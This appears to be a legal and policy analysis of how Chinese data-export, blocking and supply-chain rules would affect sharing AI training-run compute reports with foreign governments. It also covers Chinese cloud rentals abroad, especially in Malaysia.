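Since March 2024, free-trade zones have been able to write "negative lists" of the data that needs an official procedure before export. Lawyers at Guantao say the provincial cyberspace commission approves each list, and the zone then files it with the national regulators. The lists formally apply only to companies registered in the areas they cover, but DLA Piper considers them the clearest guidance so far on what counts as important data. No list in the firm's survey is devoted to cloud computing, though Tianjin's includes telecommunications.

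In its section on AI training data, the Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025版）* lists as important data algorithm source code, test data and "foundation model data" that bear on the industry's competitiveness. The better reading of "foundation model data" is that it excludes a model's total FLOP, because the section's notes limit the phrase to the samples that developers feed into a model, though an official might try to include it.

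Beijing's separate reference rules for grading data are more relevant, because their telecommunications entry covers planning, performance, monitoring, operating and statistical data about important networks and information systems. The number and speed of a cluster's chips are performance data, and the provider's usage logs are operating data. The entry could therefore cover both if the site in Inner Mongolia were important enough. The electronics entry mentions the proportion of important components made in China, and a collection of reports on chip types would help reveal that proportion.

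Customer checks may also cause difficulty. DLA Piper describes a list from Guangxi, in southern China, that covers data from credit checks and commercial due diligence if the data reflects conditions in a key industry. A cloud company that investigates the owners of every large AI developer would collect somewhat similar information.

These local rules do not bind the industry ministry. Under the Beijing measures, ministry standards take priority, even those issued only within an industry. The telecommunications entry also refers to a separate industry guide, YD/T 3867-2024. A foreign government could therefore read every public catalogue and still not know how the ministry would classify a compute report.

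Large cloud providers may also be unable to use a local list, because they may count as operators of critical information infrastructure. Shanghai's 2025 negative list excludes these operators, who have to follow the general rules.

### What the label requires

A company with important data must keep it on systems that meet at least the third level of China's security grading scheme, according to DLA Piper. The 2025 regulations require the company to appoint a senior manager as its data security officer. Companies that hold personal information on more than 10 million people need such an officer anyway, so the largest cloud providers may already have one. The company also needs official approval to send important data abroad.

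The company must carry out a risk assessment every year. Measures in force since 20 August 2026 set out the procedure, which National Law Review (2026) describes:

1. The company assesses its own data handling or hires an outside firm, which may not do the job for more than three years in a row.
2. It submits the report within 20 working days of completing the assessment and keeps it for at least three years.
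3. The regulators share the report among the cyberspace, telecommunications, police and state security authorities, and may check its accuracy.
4. If the company's handling of data changes in a way that could make it less secure, it should assess the change without waiting for the annual review. New kinds of transfers abroad are one of the examples in the official commentary.

Companies that hold only ordinary data are encouraged to carry out an assessment every three years but don't have to.

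Article 33 of the regulations requires the annual report to describe the important data's type, amount, purpose, storage location and any transfers abroad. The report does not include the data itself. If officials labelled compute records important, the state security authorities would learn from these reports which cloud companies held the records and which sent them abroad, even if the common standard gave those authorities no role. Joining the standard would probably also require an extra assessment, because a company would be sending the records abroad for a new purpose.

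Fines for neglecting the assessment start at RMB 50,000 and can reach RMB 2 million if the company refuses to correct the fault or causes a large leak. Breaking the core-data rules in a way that endangers national security can lead to a fine of RMB 2 million to 10 million and criminal charges. The authorities can also suspend the business or revoke its licence.

A company must normally assess the risks before it gives important data to another organisation, but Article 31 of the regulations exempts transfers that fulfil a legal duty. If China wrote the training-run report into law, the provider could send it to the Chinese regulator without a risk assessment. The exemption would make a reporting duty easier to introduce, but it would not cover a voluntary scheme.

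### The Hangzhou report, field by field

The table assumes a civilian developer and a report that contains nothing beyond the eight fields.

| Field | Likely class on its own | Argument for "important" | Argument against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Ordinary | It shows which company is training a large model, possibly a trade secret of a key company | The company's name and registration number are public |
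| Owner | Personal information | Control of a leading AI developer could matter to national security | One person's details mainly affect that person |
| Provider | Ordinary | It could help an attacker choose a target | The company advertises its services |
| Site | Ordinary | It may be critical infrastructure | The report gives no building plans or security arrangements |
| Chip type and number | Disputed | It shows which chips China has and could help others to restrict supplies | It covers only one rental |
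| Start and end dates | Ordinary | They show how quickly the developer works | They mean little without the other fields |
| Total FLOP | Disputed | It indicates technological strength | It is one estimate and does not show how good the model is |
| Stated purpose | Ordinary | A detailed answer could reveal an unreleased product | "Training a general-purpose language model" reveals very little |

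Officials could most easily justify calling the chip type and number fields important. If the accelerators are Chinese, the report gives some evidence of how many the country can produce. If they are restricted Nvidia chips, the report could help Washington find the supplier and cut off the route, a risk similar to the discriminatory restrictions that the annex addresses. But the Hangzhou cluster has a capacity of only 16 EFLOPS, or 0.7% of the national total in mid-2026, so it is doubtful that disclosing it would directly endanger national security.

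The total FLOP is less sensitive than the chip field, but it can reveal some of the same information. If China withheld the number of chips but shared the total of 9.95 × 10^25 FLOP and the dates, a recipient could divide the total by 180 days to get an average of 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. If the chips ran at 40% of peak speed, the cluster's peak capacity would be about 16 EFLOPS. The recipient would not know whose chips they were, but would have a good estimate of the cluster's capacity. Officials would therefore have to classify the whole report as well as its separate fields.

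The owner's name is unlikely to make the report "important data". Beijing's reference rules apply that label to personal information on more than 10 million people, or to sensitive information on more than 1 million. The threshold falls to 100,000 people when the sensitive information includes details such as bank accounts. Even hundreds of training-run reports would name far fewer than 100,000 owners.

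### From one report to a national register

The case for classifying the reports as "important data" becomes much stronger as they accumulate. If 30 developers each rented a cluster like the Hangzhou one at the same time, their reports would cover 480 EFLOPS, about 22% of the country's AI computing capacity. The reports would also show where the clusters were, which companies used them and how much those companies relied on foreign chips.

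Chinese regulators already apply this reasoning to customs records. Under the Beijing Municipal Government's list, unpublished customs data can count as important data when a company handles the records of more than 10,000 businesses or 100,000 shipments in a year and someone could use those records to work out how a strategic sector is developing. For leading companies in fields such as AI and chip manufacturing, the threshold drops to a quarter of one company's import and export records or more than 1,000 shipments. A single customs declaration would normally stay below these thresholds.

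Sending the reports abroad one at a time would probably not avoid the problem. The same list counts exports of personal information cumulatively from 1 January each year, so splitting them into small batches makes no difference. The list has no such rule for computing power, but an official could reasonably ask what a foreign government would learn from a year's reports.

The strongest argument against the label is that the government publishes many of the totals itself. According to CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书* (2025), China had 60 intelligent-computing centres in 2023 and a total computing capacity of 435 EFLOPS. The annex refers to *unpublished* statistics, so a national total would be hard to call important once the government had published it. But a register would also identify customers and their training runs, so the published totals are a better argument for sharing national figures than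 for sharing the register.

A large enough register might even become core data. Under the national standard, data can qualify either as important data that covers a field widely and directly affects political security, or because it could seriously harm national security. A register that helped another country cut off China's chip supply could arguably meet the second test.

The authorities could also classify the register as a state secret without classifying the individual reports. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* notes that the 2024 law requires security measures for data that might become a state secret when combined with other data. The requirement applies before anyone has classified the combination, so a cloud company with many large customers might have to protect its files even if none of them was secret on its own.

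China would also need a separate legal basis for the register of training runs. Article 51 of the 2025 regulations forbids officials from collecting unrelated business information during data security inspections or using what they find for other purposes, so the industry ministry could not build the register from those inspections.

### How much freedom officials have

The law gives officials discretion at almost every step. They decide whether the possible harm concerns security or the economy, how serious it is and whether it is direct enough. They can also change these decisions later. The Beijing measures require the city authorities to update the negative list promptly if they find that exporting a type of data could affect national security. A type of report that needed no export approval in the first year of a common standard could therefore need it in the second.

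Under Article 24 of the Data Security Law, the state can review the handling of even an ordinary report if that handling may affect national security, and its decision is final. Article 38 requires a regulator that holds the report to keep any commercial secrets in it confidential, so the regulator could not pass them to another government without a legal basis.

Beijing could remove much of the uncertainty without changing the Data Security Law. In June 2026, six Chinese agencies published a guide for financial information services that sets fairly clear numerical thresholds for when personal information may become important data. The guide, described in Han Kun's *从原则到细则* (2026), went from public draft to final text in less than five months. The industry ministry could write a similar guide for compute records. The ministry would have to state whether a single eight-field report is ordinary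 data, how many reports make a collection important data, and whether removing the chip numbers changes the classification.

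## Move the records across the border

A cloud company that wants to send the Hangzhou report to a foreign government has to comply with two sets of Chinese rules. The export rules control which data may leave China, whoever receives it, and they hardly restrict a report that names one or two people. The other rules control what a company may give to foreign courts and law-enforcement bodies, and they cover every record stored in China, however harmless it is.

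### Exporting the report

Seven of the eight fields contain no personal information. As long as officials treat them as ordinary data, the company can export them without any special procedure. The owner's name is personal information, and Article 38 of the PIPL gives companies three main ways to export that:

- **Security assessment.** The company applies to the Cyberspace Administration, which normally decides within 45 working days of accepting the application. An approval lasts three years.
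- **Standard contract.** The company and the foreign recipient sign a contract in the Cyberspace Administration's wording, and the company files it with the provincial office.
- **Certification.** An approved body certifies that the company's transfers meet national requirements.

In March 2024, the Cyberspace Administration exempted most small transfers. The thresholds count the people whose information a company has exported since 1 January of the current year:

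| Personal information exported | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 100,000 people, nothing sensitive | None |
| 100,000 to 1 million people, nothing sensitive | Standard contract or certification |
| Sensitive information on fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
| More than 1 million people, or sensitive information on 10,000 or more | Security assessment |

Training-run reports would stay far below these limits. China could carry out nearly 280 reportable runs a year if it used all its AI computing capacity for them. Even if every report named three owners, a year's reports would contain about 840 names, less than 1% of the 100,000 that would trigger a procedure.

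Adding even one identity number would change the result, because identity numbers are sensitive information and would require a standard contract or certification. The standard contract obliges the foreign recipient to answer the Cyberspace Administration's questions and accept its supervision. The US Commerce Department is very unlikely to sign such a contract, which is a good reason to leave identity numbers in the provider's own files.

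The largest cloud companies may not qualify for the small-transfer exemption, because it excludes operators of critical information infrastructure. Such an operator needs a security assessment to export even one owner's name, unless another exemption applies. The exemptions for flight bookings, staff records and emergencies would not help. Article 35 of the Network Data Security Management Regulations is more promising, since it allows a company to export personal information when it needs to do so to fulfil a legal duty. That duty presumably has to come from Chinese law, because otherwise any foreign government could get around the export rules by passing a law.

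If officials classified the whole report as important data, the company would need a security assessment no matter how few people the report named. According to National Law Review, the yearly risk assessment for holders of important data would not replace it. Giving a foreign agency read-only access would not avoid the procedure either, because the Cyberspace Administration treats letting someone abroad look up data stored in China as an export.

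### Giving data to a foreign authority

Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China to provide data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without approval from the competent Chinese authorities. Article 41 of the PIPL repeats the ban for personal information. Neither article sets a minimum volume or exempts ordinary data. The provider would therefore need approval to send its FLOP estimate to a German prosecutor, but not to send it to a university in Berlin.

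A company that breaks Article 36 faces a fine of RMB 100,000 to 1 million. If the consequences are serious, the fine can reach RMB 5 million, and the authorities can revoke the company's licence.

Neither law defines a law-enforcement body, so it is unclear whether the ban covers an export-control agency or an AI regulator. There is a good case that it covers BIS. The Chinese term for law enforcement, *zhifa*, commonly includes administrative agencies that inspect and fine companies, as well as the police. BIS inspects and fines companies, and it has its own criminal investigators. The European Commission can fine AI developers under the AI Act, so it would probably count too, at least when it is investigating a developer.

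The counterargument is that an agency that only collects reports on large training runs is not enforcing anything against the companies that send them. China's Securities Law also has a separate article that bars foreign securities regulators from investigating in China and requires official consent before anyone sends securities records abroad. That article would be partly redundant if the Data Security Law's general ban already covered regulators, but it is older than that law, so lawmakers may have left it in place. However, a report of restricted Nvidia chips in Inner Mongolia would interest BIS's investigators whichever office received it, so a careful provider would ask for approval.

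A reporting schedule would be hard to build around that approval. The two laws do not specify which authority should approve a compute report, how long it may take or on what grounds it may refuse. If a common standard required a report within two weeks, as the EU does for large models, the provider could miss the deadline while still finding out where to apply.

The wording of Article 36 also may not cover copies outside China. If the provider had lawfully exported the report to a subsidiary in Singapore, the subsidiary could argue that its copy was not "stored in China". Chinese officials would probably reject that argument if the provider had exported the copy so that the subsidiary could give it to BIS.

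### Decree 834 and supply-chain information

State Council Decree No. 834, published on 7 April 2026, covers industrial supply chain security. Article 13 allows the authorities to act against anyone who breaks Chinese laws or state rules when investigating or collecting information about supply chains in China. Geopolitechs' *China Moves to Shield Supply Chains and Formalize Retaliation Powers* (2026) includes an unofficial translation. The type and number of chips in the Hangzhou report could count as supply-chain information, for the same reasons officials might call them important data.

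Commentators disagree about how much this article adds. The Strategist's *There's value in supply-chain knowledge. China wants to control it* presents it as part of an effort to control who can collect and use supply-chain knowledge. According to the legal analysis in Mondaq (2026), it is a cross-reference to existing data and security laws, so a supplier audit remains legal if it breaks none of them. Jones Day (2026) thinks it mainly targets malicious collection, such as gathering data to help a foreign government choose companies to sanction.

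The narrower readings fit the text better, because Article 13 applies only to collection that already breaks another rule. Companies may still become reluctant to answer questions. According to the analysis in Mondaq, Chinese suppliers are likely to cooperate less with foreign checks, but checks are more likely to be acceptable if they follow a multilateral framework that China has joined. A compute standard that China had signed would be such a framework. An American chip supplier that questioned a data centre in Inner Mongolia on BIS's behalf would not have that protection.

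### How Decree 835 blocks a foreign demand

Decree No. 835, published on 13 April 2026, is aimed at foreign governments that apply their laws to conduct in China. Its procedure, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on "Malicious Entities"* (2026), works as follows:

1. The Ministry of Justice and other agencies examine a foreign measure. They consider whether it violates international law, whether the conduct has an appropriate connection with the foreign country, and whether the measure harms China or its citizens and companies.
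2. If the ministry finds the measure improper, it can announce the finding. No organisation or individual may then carry out the measure or help anyone else to do so.
3. A Chinese company that needs to comply can apply for permission, which covers only a specified scope.
4. The ministry can also issue a non-enforcement order under Article 13, telling companies or people not to comply.
5. The authorities can place foreign organisations and people who promote or take part in the measure on a malicious entity list. They can then freeze their assets in China, refuse them entry and forbid Chinese companies to give them data.

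Officials can inspect the premises of anyone they suspect of complying and copy documents there, according to Han Kun (2026). Chinese companies and citizens harmed by someone's compliance can sue for compensation. If the provider broke a ban by giving the report to BIS, and the developer lost its chip supply as a result, the developer could try to recover its losses from the provider.

Under Article 17 of the decree, a company that violates a non-enforcement order can face fines, a ban on government contracts and limits on its cross-border data transfers. The article lists no penalty for ignoring only the ministry's earlier public finding. Officials can still order a company that does so to stop, but the missing penalty may explain why the decree provides for orders as well as public findings.

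Decree 835 does not replace Article 36 of the Data Security Law. Article 19 of the decree gives priority to other laws and regulations on data security and judicial assistance where they provide otherwise. The provider could argue that approval under Article 36 was enough even after a finding against the foreign measure, but getting permission under both would be safer.

### The Nuctech and JD.com cases

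The Ministry of Justice has used the decree twice, both times against the European Commission. Both cases involved the EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which lets the Commission investigate whether money from a non-EU government gives a company an unfair advantage in Europe.

Nuctech is a Beijing company that makes scanners for airports and ports. The Commission inspected its Polish and Dutch branches without warning in April 2024 and opened an in-depth investigation in December 2025. It later demanded information on bank accounts, ownership structures and financing records in China, according to China Daily's *EU cross-border probe unfair* (2026). On 15 May 2026, the ministry declared these demands improper and forbade anyone to comply or assist with them. The Commission replied that they were "standard measures", according to AsiaOne's *China orders entities not to comply with EU probe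 into Nuctech*. The Commission does not appear to have announced a decision.

The Commission also wanted information from Chinese banks. EFE's *Gobierno chino ordena a sus compañías no ayudar a la UE* reports that China's Commerce Ministry accused the EU of pressuring them. If a foreign government asked a cloud provider about the Hangzhou developer, the provider would be in a similar position to those banks. It would hold records about a customer under investigation without being under investigation itself. The May ban also covered such companies.

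The second case concerned the online retailer JD.com's bid for Ceconomy, the German owner of the electronics chains MediaMarkt and Saturn. JD.com notified the Commission of the bid on 17 April 2026, and the Commission opened an in-depth investigation on 28 May. On 19 August, the Ministry of Justice declared that the Commission was improperly demanding extensive and unnecessary information located in China. It again forbade anyone to comply or assist and threatened countermeasures. The ministry relied on Articles 3 and 6 of the decree, according to Global Times' *China counters EU extraterritorial overreach in JD.com probe* (2026). The ban therefore came from a public finding rather than a non-enforcement order under Article 13.

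The Commission completed its investigation anyway. On 3 November 2026 it approved the takeover with conditions, after finding that JD.com had received Chinese subsidies through cheap financing, tax incentives and grants. JD.com must deal with Ceconomy on market terms and offer its logistics and technology services to rival retailers on the same terms. The conditions last ten years, and an independent trustee will monitor them (The Brussels Times, *EU clears JD.com's takeover of German chain, flags subsidies as market risk*). China does not appear to have carried out its threat.

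It is unclear how much information the August ban kept from the Commission. A&O Shearman's *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation* (2026) says the Commission gathered further information from the companies before deciding, but the Commission had still not published its full decision in late November. JD.com may have received permission to answer some questions, supplied records held outside China or offered enough concessions to settle the case. The Commission can decide on the facts available when a company withholds information, so a ban does not necessarily stop an investigation.

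Beijing did not object publicly to JD.com's original notification. The August ban covered only certain requests for information in China, according to News.at's *EU genehmigt Übernahme von MediaMarktSaturn durch JD.com*. Beijing therefore seems to tolerate a company filing information abroad to get a deal approved, but to object when a foreign authority asks for records inside China. Two cases do not establish a rule, and both concerned subsidies rather than AI.

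Under a compute standard, follow-up questions could cause more trouble than the report. The report's eight fixed fields are easy to defend as limited and necessary, but if the Commerce Department then asked the provider for the Hangzhou developer's bank records or full ownership structure, its demands would be much like the Commission's in the Nuctech case. The standard should therefore list the permitted follow-up questions in advance and specify which Chinese agency will answer them.

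China has also resisted American measures. On 2 May 2026, its Commerce Ministry used an older set of blocking rules for the first time, ordering companies not to comply with US sanctions on five Chinese companies, according to Jones Day. Beijing could respond similarly to the remote access rule's requirement for customer information.

### American and European limits

The United States also restricts data transfers to China. The Justice Department's data security rule, in force since April 2025, prohibits or restricts commercial deals that would give China and five other countries access to large amounts of sensitive data about Americans. The rule covers, for example, genomic data on more than 100 people, health or financial data on more than 10,000, and combinations of basic identifiers, such as names linked to device numbers, on more than 100,000.

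Reports on American training runs would probably fall outside this rule. They would name at most a few hundred owners, and a legally required report is not a commercial deal. The rule also exempts transfers that federal law or an international agreement requires or authorises. The chip numbers and FLOP totals are not personal data.

Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle in Washington. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. If OpenAI's cloud provider reported a training run to the Commerce Department, officials would need a statute or a valid regulation that allowed them to pass the report to Beijing.

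American cloud companies have more freedom than Chinese ones to answer a foreign government's questions about their customers directly. The US Stored Communications Act protects the content of customers' communications but generally lets a provider give other customer records to a foreign government. Under that law, Amazon could tell a Chinese ministry who rented a cluster in Virginia, although its contracts or other laws might prevent it. Alibaba Cloud would need Beijing's approval to answer the same question from an American law-enforcement agency.

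European law is closer to China's. Under Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign court or agency's order to hand over personal data can be enforced only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. The EU Data Act also requires cloud companies to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU where doing so would break EU law or a member state's law. European governments would therefore struggle to argue that China's approval requirement is unreasonable in principle.

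### Three routes for the Hangzhou report

Suppose the provider has completed its report and the US Commerce Department wants to see it. The department could demand the report from the provider, the provider could file it voluntarily, or a Chinese ministry could send it under a treaty. Chinese law treats these routes differently:

| Route | Procedure for exporting the owner's name | Approval to give data to a foreign authority | Risk of a ban under Decree 835 |
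|---|---|---|---|
| Direct demand to the provider | None, unless the provider operates critical infrastructure | Required if the department counts as a law-enforcement body | High |
| Voluntary filing by the provider | None, unless the provider operates critical infrastructure | Required if the recipient counts as a law-enforcement body | Lower, unless a foreign law is behind the filing |
| Transfer between governments | Security assessment by the ministry, unless the treaty sets other terms | Not required from the provider | Very low |

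BIS could demand the report directly from the provider and threaten to cut off its American technology if it refused. The provider would then need approval under Article 36 of the Data Security Law to send the report, and under Article 41 of the PIPL to include the owner's name. Leaving out the name would remove only the PIPL requirement. If the Ministry of Justice declared the demand improper, the provider's lawyers and banks would also be forbidden to help it comply.

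China could allow direct demands without amending either law. The competent authorities would have to issue a standing approval for all eight-field reports, and the Ministry of Justice would have to state that such requests are not improper. But this would let a foreign agency give orders to Chinese companies. In the Nuctech case, the ministry said it would never accept that, according to Xinhua's *China says EU's probe into Chinese company constitutes unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026).

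The provider might send the report voluntarily to reassure foreign investors or regulators. This might still violate Article 36, because the ban on providing data applies whether or not the foreign authority asked for it. The provider could instead file with a private clearing house abroad, but if the clearing house routinely passed reports to BIS, Chinese officials could treat the arrangement as a way around the ban.

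The EU's notification duty for large models already creates this problem for Chinese developers, because the information they must send to the Commission is probably stored in China. Beijing could reasonably treat the notification as an ordinary condition of access to the European market, like JD.com's. But because the Commission can also fine the developer, a strict reading of Article 36 would require approval.

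China could make voluntary filing safe by publishing guidance that approves particular recipients and fields. The provider would still need the Hangzhou developer's agreement to disclose its commercial information, and probably the owner's consent to export the name. A developer that wanted to hide a training run would refuse, so a voluntary scheme would miss some of the runs that foreign governments most wanted to know about.

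**A transfer between governments.** The provider would report to the industry ministry, which would pass the agreed fields to the Commerce Department. Because the provider would have no contact with the foreign authority, it would not need approval under Article 36. That article also directs the Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests for data under treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. Decree 835 allows governments to settle overlapping claims of jurisdiction through treaties, diplomacy or talks between the responsible agencies.

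This route needs the most new law, even though it fits existing Chinese law best. China would have to:

- require providers to report large training runs to the ministry;
- authorise the ministry to share those reports with a foreign government, despite its duty to keep commercial secrets confidential; and
- conclude an agreement that specifies the fields, the permitted uses and the follow-up questions.

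The National People's Congress Standing Committee would have to ratify the agreement if it departed from existing Chinese statutes; otherwise, government approval might be enough. The Ministry of Justice plans to work on legislation about judicial assistance in civil and commercial matters, according to Xinhua's *China to bolster opening up with better legal framework for foreign-related affairs* (2026). That legislation is unlikely to provide the missing authority, because a routine training-run report is not part of a court case.

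The owner's name would cause more difficulty on this route than on the others. Article 36 of the PIPL, which is separate from Article 36 of the Data Security Law, requires state bodies to carry out a security assessment before sending personal information abroad. It has no exemption for small volumes, so the ministry would have to assess the export of even a single name, which an ordinary company could send to a foreign business without any official procedure. Article 38 of the PIPL allows a treaty to set its own conditions for exporting personal information, so the agreement could replace these separate assessments with one set of terms for every report.

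## Cover Chinese clouds and Chinese customers abroad

A standard that stopped at China's borders would miss a large part of the computing power that Chinese companies use. Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent rent out servers abroad, and Chinese developers rent Nvidia chips from foreign companies, mainly in Southeast Asia. The most workable rule for both cases is probably that whoever controls the chips reports to the country where the chips are located. But Malaysia, the most important host, does not yet know who rents the chips on its territory.

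### Where the Chinese clouds operate

Cloud companies group their data centres into regions. A region usually contains several zones with fast links between them, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Regions and zones*. The US remote access rule counts linked data centres as one site if they share workloads, so spreading chips across a region's zones would probably not keep a customer below the rule's threshold.

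Alibaba Cloud had 107 zones in 31 regions in September 2026, including mainland China. It planned to open its first regions in Türkiye, Finland and the Netherlands over the following 12 months and to expand in Malaysia, Germany, the United Arab Emirates, France and Hong Kong, according to its announcement, *Alibaba Cloud Expands Global Infrastructure and AI Portfolio* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026). Its new Paris region is its third in Europe, after Germany and the UK. Alibaba runs its international cloud business from Singapore, so a customer in Paris may well have a contract with a Singapore company to use chips in France that a group in Hangzhou ultimately controls.

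Huawei Cloud and Tencent Cloud also have regions in Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, among other places. *Chinese cloud providers race to meet surging global AI demand* (Global Times, 2026) reports that Huawei planned to start renting out AI clusters outside China on 30 November 2026. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is opening a cloud region in Saudi Arabia inside the data centres of Mobily, a local telecoms company. A standard would have to establish whether ByteDance or Mobily can assign the chips to a customer and stop a training run.

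The number of zones is poor evidence of how many AI chips a company has abroad. Alibaba aims for more than 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2032, but that target includes China and ordinary servers (ITPro, *Alibaba Cloud eyes European gains in global infrastructure build-out*, 2026). Export licence applications are more revealing. ByteDance and Alibaba asked the US government for 1.12 million of Nvidia's H200 chips for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. BIS returned all the applications without acting on them.

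### The identity check stays in China

Alibaba Cloud requires real-name registration on an international account only when the customer buys, uses or renews a service in mainland China. The website checks for the registration when the customer selects a mainland region. A company can therefore rent servers in Kuala Lumpur without passing the Chinese identity check, and Alibaba will ask for its registration certificate only if it later wants to use the same account for servers in Beijing. Huawei Cloud also says customers must complete real-name registration to buy in its mainland regions.

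The check on an international account is also less closely tied to Chinese records. Alibaba advises people with a Chinese identity card to use its Chinese website, but a Chinese citizen can register on the international site with a passport and a scan of a foreign visa. Alibaba may therefore never receive the identity card number that a mainland account would be linked to.

These rules matter most for small rentals that a customer can buy online, since a sales team would negotiate the large ones. But no Chinese rule would make the sales team collect what the mainland check requires, and neither Chinese nor Malaysian law would make it ask who owned the customer. A common standard should therefore apply the same check in every region.

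### What Malaysia requires

Most of the known computing capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. ChinaTalk calculates from Epoch AI's data on large data centres that three sites in Johor have roughly 94% of the overseas capacity at sites linked to Chinese tenants. This figure is only an estimate because ChinaTalk infers who some of the tenants are.

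Malaysia has controlled the chips on their way out of the country but not on their way in:

- **Imports.** A company does not need a licence to import AI chips.
- **Exports.** Since July 2025, a company has needed a permit to export high-performance US AI chips or move them through Malaysia.
- **Customers.** Data centres do not have to disclose who uses their computing power.

The industry estimates that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. But the country's second finance minister described the large cloud companies there as "generally western-dominated" in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Both could be right, because Chinese customers may use data centres that Western companies own, but the government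 has no customer records to check this. On 1 December 2026, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that he has asked Washington for a list of the importers.

Nvidia demands more from its cloud partners in Malaysia than the government does. The partners must give Nvidia some information about their customers and limit their Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer.

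Malaysia's government is drafting a law that would make data centres disclose their location, operator, electricity use, imported GPUs and the identity of their "hyperscale" customers, meaning very large cloud companies. It expects to put a data centre bill before Parliament in 2027. The law would be a good start for a customer standard, but it has two weaknesses. Data centres would presumably have to name Alibaba as a hyperscale customer, but not a developer that rented chips from Alibaba. The duty to declare GPUs will also cover only those under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). A cluster of Chinese chips in Johor might therefore go undeclared, even if a customer used it for a training run above 10^26 FLOP.

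The Speedmatrix case shows how many companies can stand between a data centre and the people using its chips. Speedmatrix is the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under US investigation for possible chip smuggling. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL. An Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, Apex Enterprise Solutions, had financed Speedmatrix and taken its IT equipment as collateral, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). YTL called reports that its data centres had helped transfer Nvidia chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue".

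In November 2026 the US government put Speedmatrix, Megaspeed and Apex on its Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may sell to them. Malaysia then advised data centres not to serve the listed companies. But earlier that month Johari had said he could not see which law he would use to investigate Speedmatrix if it bought the GPUs for its own use in the data centres (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)). If the New York Times is right, a standard based on control of the chips would have required Speedmatrix to name Alibaba, and Alibaba to name any large customer of its own. YTL could have told the government only that Speedmatrix was its tenant.

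### How much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated that foreign clouds would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. It added up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and rentals from foreign clouds, and converted them into Nvidia H100 equivalents. Smuggled chips would supply another 7%, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

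The institute published its estimate before the November 2026 remote access rule, so it is a forecast of what would have happened without that rule. The table gives the institute's figures, taken from ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), alongside ChinaTalk's later estimate.

| Estimate | Total available to China (H100 equivalents) | Rented abroad | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
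| Institute for Progress, 2026 | 4.6 million | 1 million | 22% |
| Institute for Progress, forecast for the end of 2027 | 8.8 million | 2.8 million | 32% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026, all computing power | Not given | Not given | About 20% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026, usable for the most advanced models | About 3.6 million | About 1.2 million | About 33% |

The two estimates roughly agree that Chinese companies rented about a fifth of their computing power abroad in 2026. ChinaTalk's higher share covers only the chips China can use to train the most advanced models. Rented chips make up more of that total because they tend to be in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones.

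Both organisations favour tighter controls, which gives them a reason to emphasise China's dependence on foreign clouds. The figures are also very uncertain. ChinaTalk's own estimate in April was more than a third of all China's computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expressed confidence only that its total was within an order of magnitude, mainly because outsiders did not know how much computing power Chinese companies rented abroad or how many chips smugglers brought in. Customer records would largely solve the first problem.

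Some developers depend on foreign data centres much more than the average suggests. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Lin cites a person familiar with Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, who said that the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power.

It is too early to know how many of these rentals the remote access rule will stop. Oracle had reportedly agreed to lease Tencent 100,000 chips for five years. According to ChinaTalk, it pulled out in early November, before BIS published the rule, because US officials were worried about the deal. But the exemption for recommender systems could be very large. DayOne, which runs the two biggest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from one customer with a short-video platform, which ChinaTalk thinks is ByteDance.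 ByteDance needs a great deal of computing to recommend videos, and it also trains large AI models. BIS would have to rely heavily on ByteDance's own account of which chips it uses for each purpose.

Chinese companies could also move their rentals to the United States, where the remote access rule does not apply. Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned in May that restricting only data centres outside the United States would encourage this. A common standard would therefore have to cover American data centres as well as those in Malaysia.

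### A chip supplier asks about Alibaba's customers

In a hypothetical case, a Malaysian company owns 4,000 H100s in Kuala Lumpur. Alibaba rents all of them and sells the computing power through its Malaysian cloud region. One of its customers is a Singapore subsidiary of the Hangzhou developer. When the Malaysian company orders more chips, the supplier asks who owns the region's customers.

The supplier has to ask because the existing chips have an aggregate TPP of about 63 million, more than five times the US threshold. The Malaysian company needs a licence whoever the customers are, because Alibaba has its headquarters in China. But BIS decides on applications case by case and would probably want to know who was using the chips. If Alibaba had tried to buy the chips itself, BIS would normally have refused the licence, according to Katten.

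| Legal order | What it requires | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The supplier must obtain information on the ownership of the data centre's customers and be able to show it to BIS | If the data centre refuses, the supplier may have to cancel the sale |
| Malaysia | Companies have no duty to disclose their customers yet, but confidentiality agreements and data protection law can restrict disclosure | A customer could sue, or object to the release of its owners' names |
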